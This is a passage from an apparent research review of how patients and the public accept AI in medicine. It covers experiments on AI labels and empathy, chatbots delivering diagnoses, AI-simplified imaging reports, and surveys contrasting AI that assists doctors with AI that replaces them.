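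On a five-point scale, patients were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies written by AI than with replies written by doctors, and they felt 0.43 points more cared for. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label. The label had about the same effect on both kinds of text, so for this kind of message, an honestly labeled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled doctor's reply (0.30 − 0.13). The doctors were trying to write realistic replies, and a doctor with more time could probably have closed some of the gap.

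Cavalier and colleagues had expected patients to mind the AI label more on a message about possible cancer than on one about a refill, as would happen if the stakes explained acceptance. They found no such difference, although they say the sample may have been too small to detect one. Answers to a follow-up question suggest that patients cared more about the doctor's role than about the stakes. The most popular disclosure of AI use, which a third of patients ranked first, named the doctor as the author and mentioned only "the support of automated tools".

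### Does the label hurt empathy more than trust?

In the work by Reis and colleagues, an AI label lowered ratings of a reply's reliability as much as ratings of its empathy. The experiments do not show the pattern implied by the common prediction, which is that the label should lower ratings of relational qualities most, because people might accept that a machine knows the facts but not that it cares.

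Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, found something closer to the reverse. They asked 249 Chinese undergraduates to imagine that they were unwell and to read a scripted online consultation, described as being with an AI, an AI with doctors involved, or a doctor. The diagnosis was either AIDS or heart disease, which is also serious but much less stigmatized. The students found the doctor more credible than the AI (4.85 against 4.55 on a seven-point scale) and were more inclined to follow the doctor's advice. On the relational measures, which were empathy, closeness and comfort in revealing personal information, their ratings of the two did not differ reliably.

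Each student read the consultation first without reasons for the diagnosis, and then in a longer version that explained it. In the longer version, the doctor did score higher for empathy (5.08 against 4.59 for the AI). Credibility rose from 4.20 to 5.12 with the explanation, an increase about three times the gap between the doctor and AI labels. But the explained version always came second, so the order may account for part of the increase. The students were also under 19 on average and had none of the symptoms, which makes them poor stand-ins for someone who has just learned of a serious illness.

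People can be less willing to see a doctor who uses AI, even for paperwork. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a doctor whose description either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 for administrative AI, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.15 for therapeutic AI. The three AI versions did not differ significantly. Administration is neither interpretive nor relational work, so a general suspicion of AI in medicine explains this result better than the division between the two.

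The penalty also appears outside ordinary medical advice. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people found the same AI-written emotional support more empathic when they thought a human had sent it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians also gave better ratings to psychological advice they believed an expert had written, although their guesses about whether AI or an expert had written it were right at roughly chance level.

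### Is the penalty shrinking?

Cavalier and colleagues, whose data are from 2023, thought patients might mind the AI label less as AI became familiar. The later evidence is mixed. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read health advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and still found the human nurse's advice more credible.

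The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. The researchers wrote some of the advice to fit common expectations, such as going to an emergency department with chest discomfort, and some to defy them, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Participants found the expected advice more credible from every source, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for a question about diet. Worried patients may therefore trust a cautious machine more readily than one that correctly tells them to stay at home. People who were sceptical of doctors thought more highly of the AI nurse's competence and less of the human nurse's, so an average penalty for AI can hide a group with the opposite preference.

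By contrast, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no penalty. Participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice for overall quality, whichever label it carried. This may be an early sign of change, but 31% of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have paid attention to the label. People may also be more relaxed about AI in relationship advice than in medicine. The experiments differ too much in their subjects and labels to show a trend over time, and detecting one would require repeating an older experiment with the same wording.

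### Choosing a person over a more accurate machine

Ratings are an imperfect guide to choices, and in most of this research participants judged the reply they were given and could not choose another source. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding in its title. The finding is good support for the claim that people value attention because it comes from a person. If they wanted only the most comforting words, they would have chosen the source whose words they rated higher. Part of the preference could still be habit, or a hope that a human will do something practical afterwards.

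Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, put a similar choice to 36 real patients who were about to have a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The study took place during the conversation in which a doctor explains the operation and its risks before the patient consents. The first 12 patients asked the doctor their questions as usual. For the next 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out its answers. For the last 12, the doctor did the same, but ChatGPT was told to draw only on a document the hospital had prepared.

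All three groups preferred less accurate information from a human doctor to more accurate information from an AI alone. The preference was not strong, with averages from 0.58 to 2.33 on a scale where 1 meant a slight preference and 2 a moderate one. Watching the AI answer their questions did not change the patients' minds, but the AI they watched was not as accurate as the one in the hypothetical choice. Doctors found false or misleading statements in 38% of the ordinary ChatGPT answers and in 10% of those based on the hospital's document, and corrected them before the patients left, so the patients had just seen a reason to want a doctor present.

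Patients also asked more questions when the AI was there, averaging 3.3 each with ordinary ChatGPT and 4.3 with the hospital's version, compared with 1.7 with the doctor alone. Perhaps they worried less about wasting a surgeon's time, or perhaps the novelty encouraged them. The hospital filled the groups one after another instead of at random, so the patients or the doctors' manner may also have differed between groups.

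Consent conversations are largely relational work, but the Berlin result does not support the common prediction if patients would also give up accuracy for a human in interpretive work. About two-thirds said they would in the radiology survey that AuntMinnie reported.

### Confiding in a machine

Patients may disclose more to a machine because it is not a person. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University argued this in the BMJ in February 2026. According to *Patients prefer AI to human doctors for sensitive disclosures*, a summary of her article on the blog Avoid Cancer and Other Diseases, patients in the 1960s were already more candid with non-human interfaces than with clinicians. Patients disclose more about alcohol, suicidal thoughts, partner violence and sexual behaviour in paper or online questionnaires than in face-to-face consultations. Blease argues that a screen cannot sigh or raise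 an eyebrow, and has no social power over the patient.

Most of this evidence is not about AI. Some of it comes from paper questionnaires, and the Danish patients Blease mentions, who prefer to raise embarrassing subjects in writing, are writing to a human doctor. Patients seem to be more candid when they don't have to talk face to face. AI offers the same advantage and can also ask follow-up questions, but AI itself is probably not the reason for the candour.

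Studies of chatbots provide weaker evidence for the same pattern. IET's *Patients more likely to discuss some health conditions with AI* reports research by the University of Westminster and University College London. People preferred to talk to a professional about severe conditions such as cancer, but this preference was weaker for milder conditions and those that carry a stigma. In *Use of generative AI for health among urban youth in Pakistan*, young people said they could ask ChatGPT about sexual health, mental health or weight without being lectured. One woman said doctors had shamed her about such things. Another participant valued being able to ask the same question five different ways.

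Guo and Chen's experiment is the main evidence against the idea that stigma drives people towards machines. If it did, the students who read about AIDS should have rated the AI relatively higher than those who read about heart disease, and they did not. They also felt no more comfortable about sharing personal details with the AI (4.28) than with the doctor (4.44). This is weak evidence against Blease, though, because the students were reading somebody else's script and, unlike the young people in Pakistan, had nothing embarrassing to reveal.

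These findings don't fit the common prediction well. Drawing out a private worry is relational work, yet some patients find it easier to confide in a machine. Pugh's idea is that human attention is valuable because the other person could have judged harshly. That may explain why a doctor's acceptance is worth having and also why it is harder to start confiding in a doctor. A patient might reasonably want to tell the machine first and the doctor afterwards, which is close to Blease's proposal that AI take a preliminary history.

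Patients may misjudge how private their conversations with AI are. One of the young people in Pakistan was at ease with AI because it was not "going to tell anyone". But a company may store what a user types, and Blease lists data safety among her concerns. If patients learned that their conversations had leaked, they might become less candid with machines than with doctors, who have a professional duty of confidentiality.

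### Explaining results with AI

Hospitals could use AI to put the reports on patient portals into plain words. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, gave 314 patients at two hospitals in Milan pairs of reports on the same examination. A radiologist had written one, and the other was ChatGPT's simplification of it, about 50 words long. The patients did not know which was which.

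Patients preferred the AI version of the mammogram report to the radiologist's text in 63.3% of 2,965 comparisons. The figure was almost the same, 62.4%, even for reports in the category most suggestive of cancer. Their choices depended mostly on which report they understood better, and less on their ratings of empathy. The radiologists' text was not written for patients, so the result does not show that AI explains a mammogram better than a radiologist who is trying to be clear.

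The Milan team also asked 20 doctors to check the simplified reports. The doctors mostly preferred the radiologists' versions for themselves, but in 81% of evaluations they thought the AI versions were better for patients. In 10.5% of evaluations, they considered the AI version potentially misleading. They found no major errors, such as naming the wrong breast, but a patient who reads a misleading summary alone may not learn of the mistake until the appointment.

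Simpler reports may also shorten appointments. In a Chinese study that Richter and colleagues include, patients who received pathology reports simplified by AI scored 7.98 out of 10 for understanding, compared with 5.23 for those who received the standard version. The time needed to explain the report fell from 35 minutes to 10. Shorter explanations help a busy clinic, but whether they are good for patients depends on how the other 25 minutes had been used, since some of that time may have gone to reassurance rather than explaining terms.

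The radiation oncology department at ChristianaCare, an American health system, has made an AI avatar of each of its physicians, with a cloned voice, to explain treatment to cancer patients at home before their first visit. In a study of 1,464 patients, announced in 2026, those who watched their own doctor's avatar understood more and felt less stress than those who watched a standard educational video. The announcement gives no figures for these differences. The avatar videos also had personalised scripts and new illustrations, which may have helped as much as the familiar face. The avatar follows a script, and its appeal presumably depends on the real doctor the patient is about to meet, so it extends a human relationship rather than replacing one.

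### When a chatbot gives the diagnosis first

Some patients now learn from a chatbot that they have cancer. For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) approached 27 recently diagnosed patients at an oncology clinic in Turkey and, in July 2026, interviewed the 20 who had used a chatbot since their diagnosis. One of them, a 42-year-old woman, had not understood the terms in her biopsy report, so she uploaded it and asked the chatbot to interpret it. The chatbot told her that she had breast cancer, and she then made an appointment with her doctor.

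Others used chatbots in the days between seeing a result and hearing from the clinic. A 34-year-old woman said she first felt relieved when the chatbot interpreted her report, but that hearing it from her doctor was "a completely different feeling". Another woman did not sleep until morning after reading the chatbot's answer. Her doctor later reassured her, and she stopped asking machines about illness. Relief from the chatbot tended to be temporary, and patients mostly felt secure only after a doctor had confirmed its answer.

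A man with stomach cancer thought that a doctor and a machine might give him the same answer, but that the doctor would prepare him for it while the machine would say it directly. The preparation he described matches the SPIKES protocol. A designer could build the warning and careful pacing he wanted into a chatbot. But patients who upload a report to a general-purpose chatbot usually want to know at once what it means, and are unlikely to get the slower version unless they ask for it.

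The interviewer was an oncologist at the clinic who was treating some of the patients, so they may have spoken more generously about doctors than they would have to a stranger. Some had good reason to be careful. When one man told his doctor what AI had said, the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Other patients didn't mention their chatbots because they expected a similar reaction. Fear of judgement can lead some people to confide in a chatbot and also stop them from telling their doctor about it.

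These interviews show that AI does disclose results to patients, but they cannot show how patients would fare if a hospital used AI for this deliberately. The experiments do not answer that question either, because none of the three had AI tell patients for the first time that they were seriously ill. The Duke patients read invented messages, the Milan patients read sample reports, and the ChristianaCare patients already knew they had cancer. A fair trial would need a system built for the task, a clinician ready to take over, and a comparison with the care patients get now, which for some is a portal notification and a wait of several days.

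In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves psychotherapy, a kind of relational work, for licensed humans. Companies may not offer therapy by AI, and therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions or conduct the therapeutic conversation with a client. Therapists may still use it for administrative and support tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, with the client's written consent if the software records the session. The ban fits the common prediction that AI will be less accepted in relational work, but it reflects the views of lawmakers rather than patients, and some people clearly do want to talk to a machine about their mental health. The act concerns mental health care, so a chatbot that explains a biopsy report would probably fall outside it.

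## Surveys of patients and the public

In surveys, patients and the public usually welcome medical AI as long as a doctor stays in charge. Contrary to the common prediction, the surveys mostly do not show people insisting on a doctor's control much less for interpretive work than for relational work, although the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### Hospital patients in 43 countries

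*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of hospital patients on this subject. A team led from the Charité hospital in Berlin collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About half of the patients were visiting a radiology department.

For one question, patients had to suppose that AI was about as accurate as doctors and then choose who should make a diagnosis.

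| Who makes the diagnosis | Patients who preferred this |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| AI and physicians together, and physicians decide | 72.9% |
| AI and physicians together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and physicians together, and AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Diagnosis is interpretive work, so the prediction implies that many of these patients should have been content with AI alone, but hardly any chose it. About 80% wanted a physician to make the final decision. Similarly, 75% of cancer patients in the Dallas survey wanted a clinician to tell them about a future cancer, though the alternative there was a patient portal, not a conversational AI.

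The result is good evidence that patients do not want AI to replace doctors in diagnosis, but it doesn't show how many would refuse a diagnosis from AI alone. A patient who would prefer to have both may still accept AI alone if a hospital offers nothing else.

Patients responded more positively when the question did not specify the doctor's role. Of those surveyed, 59.3% rated certified AI software that analyses X-rays positively and 12.3% rated it negatively. For software that diagnoses cancer, 54.6% were positive, and 42.9% said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them.

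The survey also gives some evidence that patients accept AI less when the stakes are higher. Asked how far medicine should use AI, 88.6% of patients accepted it for minor illnesses such as a cold, 60.7% for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34.0% for severe ones such as cancer, while 11.4% rejected it for every disease. But the answer options ran from minor to severe, which may have led patients to think they should accept AI for some diseases and not others. Busch and colleagues also mention a study of 2,675 patients, by Robertson and colleagues, in which disease severity made no significant difference.

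The survey used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, and patients returned them in a drop box. Nobody knows how many people ignored them, or whether those people liked AI less. The large number of answers does not fix this, because it reduces only the error due to chance. Answers also varied a lot from hospital to hospital, so the worldwide averages depend partly on which hospitals took part. Still, it is hard to imagine a bias big enough to reverse a gap of 72.9% to 4.4%.

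The age of the data is a bigger problem. The hospitals collected the answers between February and November 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and 72% of the patients said they knew little or nothing about AI. Of those who called themselves experts, 83% had a favourable view of AI in medicine, compared with 38% of those who had never heard of AI. If knowledge causes approval, a survey today would probably find more support. But people who already like AI may also be more likely to read about it.

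Patients in worse health were more sceptical of AI in medicine. Of the 199 who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of it, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that people with chronic illness are more often depressed and have had more bad experiences with health care. If so, their answers may reflect their feelings about medicine as much as their views on AI.

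### Eight uses of AI in cancer care

Patients with a serious illness are sometimes less wary. Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues surveyed 330 people with cancer at clinics of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, between September and December 2024 (*Patients’ Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, 2026). Most were in treatment, and 80.5% of those surveyed expected AI to improve cancer care within five years. Patients in treatment were no more worried than the others.

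This survey comes closest to testing the prediction directly, because the same patients rated their comfort with AI in eight parts of their care, some interpretive and some closer to counselling.

| Use of AI | Patients who were comfortable | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 80.2% | Interpretive |
| Advice on exercise | 78.2% | Relational |
| Advice on diet | 74.8% | Relational |
| Advice on herbs and supplements | 72.4% | Relational |
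| Diagnosis | 70.4% | Interpretive |
| Managing symptoms | 67.5% | Mixed |
| Planning treatment | 64.8% | Mixed |
| Prognosis (the likely course of the disease) | 61.5% | Interpretive |

The division between interpretive and relational work does not explain this order. Interpretive tasks come first, fifth and last. On average, 70.7% of patients were comfortable with AI doing the three interpretive tasks and 75.1% with AI giving the three kinds of advice, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The labels are debatable, since advice about diet can be little more than information, and a prognosis takes interpretive work to reach and relational work to deliver. Counting prognosis as relational would bring the results closer to the prediction, but more patients were still comfortable with AI giving advice on exercise than with AI making a diagnosis.

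The stakes of each use fit patients' answers better than the division between interpretive and relational work does. A poor suggestion about exercise usually does little harm, while a wrong treatment plan may kill the patient. On average, 76% of patients were comfortable with the four uses at the top of the table, compared with 66% for the four at the bottom.

Screening is harder to explain, because a missed cancer is very serious. Perhaps these patients thought of screening as a first check that doctors follow up. They also already had cancer, so for many of them a screening error was less dangerous than it would be for a healthy woman having a mammogram. Each percentage could be off by four or five points, so neighbouring rows may be in the wrong order, but the 19-point gap between screening and prognosis is too large to be chance.

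All eight figures concern AI that assists a doctor. Patients who helped develop the questionnaire wanted it to distinguish AI that a physician supervises from AI that works by itself, and Santos Teles and colleagues describe the results as comfort with doctors using AI. The order of the figures might well be different if the AI worked alone.

The patients' worries were also mixed. About half (49.1%) were concerned about losing human interaction with their doctors, a relational worry, and nearly as many (47.9%) were concerned about medical errors, a worry about performance. Patients who used AI at least once a week were less concerned overall (30%) than those who used it less often (53.6%).

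The survey had a high response rate (86%), but it covered one centre, and 77% of the patients had a college degree. Research staff approached them in the clinic and handed them a tablet, which may have encouraged polite answers.

### What people give up for accuracy

Surveys usually let people say they want accuracy, oversight and a doctor without having to choose among them. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, made 3,000 American adults choose. The respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a nearby clinic would photograph the rash, and AI would give an initial diagnosis. Respondents then saw six pairs of versions of this visit, side by side, and picked one from each pair.

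The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits, including the AI's accuracy and whether a clinician was present. They could then calculate how much each feature changed the probability that someone would choose a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
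| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the FDA | No approval | +11.1 points |
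| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

These effects are averages over all the other features. Respondents always chose between two visits, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. An effect of 18.4 points means they chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time.

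Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most, which supports the performance explanation, but this depends on the starting point. The 32.5 points measure the gap between an AI that is better than a specialist and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which no clinic should be using. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the presence of a clinician adds. If the effects simply add up, people would slightly prefer a clinician with an AI as good as a general practitioner to a better-than-specialist AI alone. The researchers did not test particular combinations, so this is only an estimate.

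The experiment also shows that people want a clinician present even for interpretive work. Judging a rash from a photograph is almost purely interpretive, and a rash is rarely dangerous. Bracic and colleagues intended the clinician to represent oversight, but respondents read only that one would be present, so it is unclear whether they wanted someone to check the AI and answer for its mistakes or someone to talk to.

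The University of Michigan article *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* overstates these results in its title, since respondents chose many visits with no doctor nearby. Every visit in the experiment also used AI, so the results cannot show how many people would rather avoid AI altogether. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns in the same article that clinicians will not always be available, or have the time or skill to oversee AI. This matters most in places with few doctors, where AI could do the most good and patients are least likely to get the clinician they want.

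Accuracy mattered less to patients in the Berlin-led survey, where 70.2% preferred an AI with high accuracy and reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not follow. The question did not specify how much more accurate the second AI was, and patients may have considered "high" accuracy good enough.

### Scans that only AI reads

The hardest test of the prediction is whether patients would let AI read a scan with no radiologist involved. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people waiting for a CT or MRI scan at an Alabama hospital in summer 2024. Of the 218 who answered, 65.6% would not accept a screening scan assessed only by an algorithm, 19.3% were neutral and 15.1% would accept it. In the survey AuntMinnie reported, about two-thirds preferred a human reader.

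Of the same patients, 71% would want AI applied to their images if there were strong evidence that it improved care, and 86% would want it if it could find diseases that a doctor would otherwise miss.

The 65.6% may not be a fixed limit. Patients were not told how accurate the algorithm was, and many probably assumed it was worse than a radiologist. The question also described the scan as having no human oversight, which was bound to put people off. Many patients do not know who reads their scans now, so some may have been defending a doctor they had never thought about before. The question was also about screening scans in general, and women invited for a mammogram might answer differently.

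The prediction still does badly here. Only about one patient in seven accepted handing over the reading of scans to AI, although this is the standard example of work that people are expected to be willing to hand over. Patients also wanted to know about AI and to have a say. About nine in ten thought they should be able to opt out, even if their doctors believed the AI was helpful.

### AI in mental health care

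Therapy is the standard example of relational work. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 of 100 uses and marked whether they thought each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. The table gives the results for five uses in health care.

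| Use of AI | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Called it risky | Called it beneficial | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support during personal crises | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 58% |
| Triage of patients in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 38% |
| An AI psychologist as the main source of mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 42% |
| Diagnosis of mental health conditions | 3.10 | 82% | 30% | 39% |
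| Medical advice with no health professional involved | 2.98 | 88% | 23% | 23% |

People found an AI psychologist about as acceptable as an AI that diagnoses mental illness, although the psychologist's work is relational and diagnosis is interpretive. They were more accepting of AI for emotional support, the most purely relational of the five uses they rated and the only one that scored above the neutral point of 4.

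Eriksson and colleagues explain such differences with a simple equation. For personal uses of AI, it is

$$A = 3.90 - 1.04R + 2.72B - 1.16D - 1.59U - 0.11L$$

where $A$ is the average acceptability and the other letters stand for the share of people who called a use risky ($R$), beneficial ($B$), dishonest ($D$) or unnatural ($U$), or thought it lowered accountability ($L$). Almost nobody called emotional support or the AI psychologist dishonest. The equation gives about 4.2 for emotional support and 3.3 for the AI psychologist, close to the actual ratings. Emotional support does better because people see more benefit in it (worth 0.73 points) and less risk (0.46 points), and these advantages easily outweigh the penalty for seeming more unnatural (0.25 points).

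The "unnatural" rating is the closest this survey comes to measuring Pugh's idea that some attention is valuable because it comes from a person. People rated AI as more unnatural for emotional support than for diagnosis, as the prediction implies. But unnaturalness was only one of several considerations, and it was not the decisive one for a machine that offers comfort.

Eriksson and colleagues predicted each use's average acceptability with an equation fitted to the other 99 uses, and the predictions explained 91.4% of the differences between uses. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. The equation may predict acceptability so well partly because people who dislike a use tick every criticism of it. When the researchers gave equal weight to the opinions of people who approved and people who disapproved of a use, the equation still explained 46.6%. About 70 people rated each use, so small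 differences between the ratings mean little.

### How "assist" and "replace" change the answer

The share of people who accept AI in diagnosis ranges from under 5% to over 80% across surveys. Much of this variation comes from wording, above all whether the question describes AI that helps a doctor or AI that works alone.

*Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports two nationally representative surveys by the psychologists Michael Sobolev and Patrycja Sleboda. Only 17% of Americans trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. People were more positive about a specific tool that helps clinicians spot cervical cancer in digital images, and Sobolev said the size of this gap surprised the researchers. The question about the tool included a disease, a purpose and a clinician, while the general question probably made people think of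 a machine replacing their doctor.

| What people accepted or wanted | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds diseases a doctor would otherwise miss | 86% | McGhee and colleagues |
| AI that assists with diagnosis | 70% | Santos Teles and colleagues |
| AI as a doctor's second opinion | 68% | Busch and colleagues |
| AI software that diagnoses cancer | 55% | Busch and colleagues |
| AI trusted as much as a human expert to diagnose | 17% | Medical Economics |
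| A screening scan that only AI assesses | 15% | McGhee and colleagues |
| AI alone, chosen as the best of five arrangements | 4% | Busch and colleagues |

The surveys covered different people in different years, so small gaps between rows are not informative. But in the Alabama and Berlin-led surveys, the same patients gave both an answer near the top of the table and one near the bottom. The drop in acceptance from assistance to substitution is therefore real, and it is much larger than any gap between interpretive and relational tasks in the Memorial Sloan Kettering survey.

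The difference also helps reconcile older results. Busch and colleagues cite an American survey by Khullar and colleagues in which 31% accepted AI for diagnosing cancer and 55% for making diagnoses from chest X-rays. They note that its questions focused on AI that might replace physicians, while their own question about severity covered AI that either supplements or replaces them. Both tasks in the American survey are interpretive, so the 24-point gap between them fits the stakes explanation better than the common prediction.

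*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* covers nine studies that compared AI alone, a physician alone and a combination of the two, and most patients preferred the combination. In one study, on skin cancer, 83.4% chose AI-assisted screening over either alternative. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes an interview study of ten Danish patients, who were willing to share their data with AI that supported their family doctor but not with AI that replaced the doctor. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, trust in AI is lowest for surgery, which is mainly manual work and so falls outside the division between interpretive and relational work.

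The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In the Berlin-led survey, 71.4% of patients preferred hospitals and practices that use AI, while 57.6% had a positive view of AI in medicine. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients see AI as a sign of a modern hospital. A simpler explanation is that the question about preference had no neutral option. McGhee and colleagues included one when they asked almost the same question about imaging centres, and 62.8% chose it, while 22.8% preferred a centre with AI.

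### From tasks to whole occupations

Surveys about occupations give the common prediction more support. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Each person rated the occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

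The increase suggests that much of the resistance to AI is about performance. To find the resistance that better technology would not remove, Friis and Riley developed a scale of moral repugnance. It measures how far people think using AI in a job is wrong regardless of the benefits, for example because it offends human dignity or betrays trust. People rejected even the better and cheaper AI for a small group of occupations, including therapists, childcare workers and clergy.

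Comparing people's repugnance toward AI with its capabilities gives two groups of occupations. In "moral friction zones", which include school psychologists and fraud examiners, AI is capable but people object to its use. In "latent zones", which include cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept AI but it is not yet capable. Fraud examiners mostly interpret evidence and cashiers deal with people, so neither example fits a simple rule that people accept AI for interpretive work but not for relational work.

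The Harvard Business School AI Institute summary does not place radiologists, pathologists, nurses, physicians or genetic counsellors on the scale. It describes the protected occupations as involving caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Nurses do the first two, so they are probably closer to therapists than radiologists and pathologists are. Genetic counselling combines interpretive and relational work and could fall on either side.

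Repugnance cannot fully explain the remaining opposition. Even when respondents imagined a better and cheaper AI, the public did not support its use in 42% of occupations, far more than the small group considered sacred. Some respondents may not have believed in such an AI, and others may have worried about the people who would lose their jobs.

The result for therapists seems to conflict with the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, in which people mildly accepted emotional support from AI and were only moderately opposed to an AI psychologist. The difference between a task and a role may explain this. Someone can be glad a chatbot is available at 3 a.m. and still think it wrong to abolish the profession of therapist. Conversely, people might be willing to replace radiologists as a profession but still want one to look at their own scan.

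### What workers want to hand over

The people who do a job may see it differently from the public. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), after thinking about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting AI to do a task was to free up time for more valuable work.

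Workers also rated how much human involvement each task needs, and the tasks they rated highest stood out for the amount of interpersonal communication they involve. This fits the common prediction and comes from people who know the work. But Shao and colleagues also asked AI experts, who linked the need for people to specialist knowledge as well as to communication. Editing, which is closer to interpretation than to care, was the only occupation in which workers mostly thought human involvement essential.

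When workers talked about AI in their own words, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16%, or about one in twenty of all the workers, objected to its lack of human qualities.

Workers' desire to automate a task was only weakly correlated with experts' ratings of how capable AI was at it (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In the Harvard survey, by contrast, public support nearly doubled when AI was described as better and cheaper. These results are compatible because members of the public are judging a service, while workers are also considering which tasks they enjoy, and they were less keen to give those up. Radiologists who enjoy reading images may feel the same way, as some of the Danish clinicians did. However, Shao and colleagues studied computer work across the whole economy,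 so their survey does not show whether this is true in medicine.

### How far the answers predict behaviour

Ana Bracic reasonably argues in the University of Michigan article that her team's experiment captures choices, which reveal more than people's statements about what matters in the abstract. But the choices were hypothetical, and her team acknowledges in its paper that preferences in an online experiment may not match what people do.

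In medicine, what people say they want can differ greatly from what they do. Of the knee patients in Chicago, 85% wanted to be able to contact their radiologist, but only one of them called. In the Alabama survey, 86% wanted AI that could find diseases a doctor would miss, but only 36.5% would pay an extra fee for it, and 27% would pay nothing if their insurer did not cover it. The payment questions were also hypothetical, but they made people consider what they would give up.

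An older study by Longoni and Bonezzi comes closest to measuring real behaviour. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* reports that 26% of people in the study signed up for a diagnosis by AI, compared with 40% for a diagnosis by a human provider. People were therefore more reluctant to use AI, even though diagnosis is interpretive work. But the gap is much smaller than in the Berlin-led survey, where patients could compare all the options and almost none chose AI alone. Quite a few people seem to accept AI when it is the only option offered.

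Longoni and Bonezzi also found that most people preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. But the risk was hypothetical. Somebody with a real lump might think harder about the choice, and could decide either way.

Surveys also tend to leave out the practical reasons for using a machine. Bracic and colleagues told respondents that all the visits cost the same, and they did not vary the waiting time. Speed seems to have mattered to the British women who got their biopsy results by phone, and it could matter just as much for a scan. A patient who says she wants a radiologist may still take an AI reading today over a radiologist's reading in three weeks, but neither the Berlin-led survey nor the Michigan experiment offered that choice.
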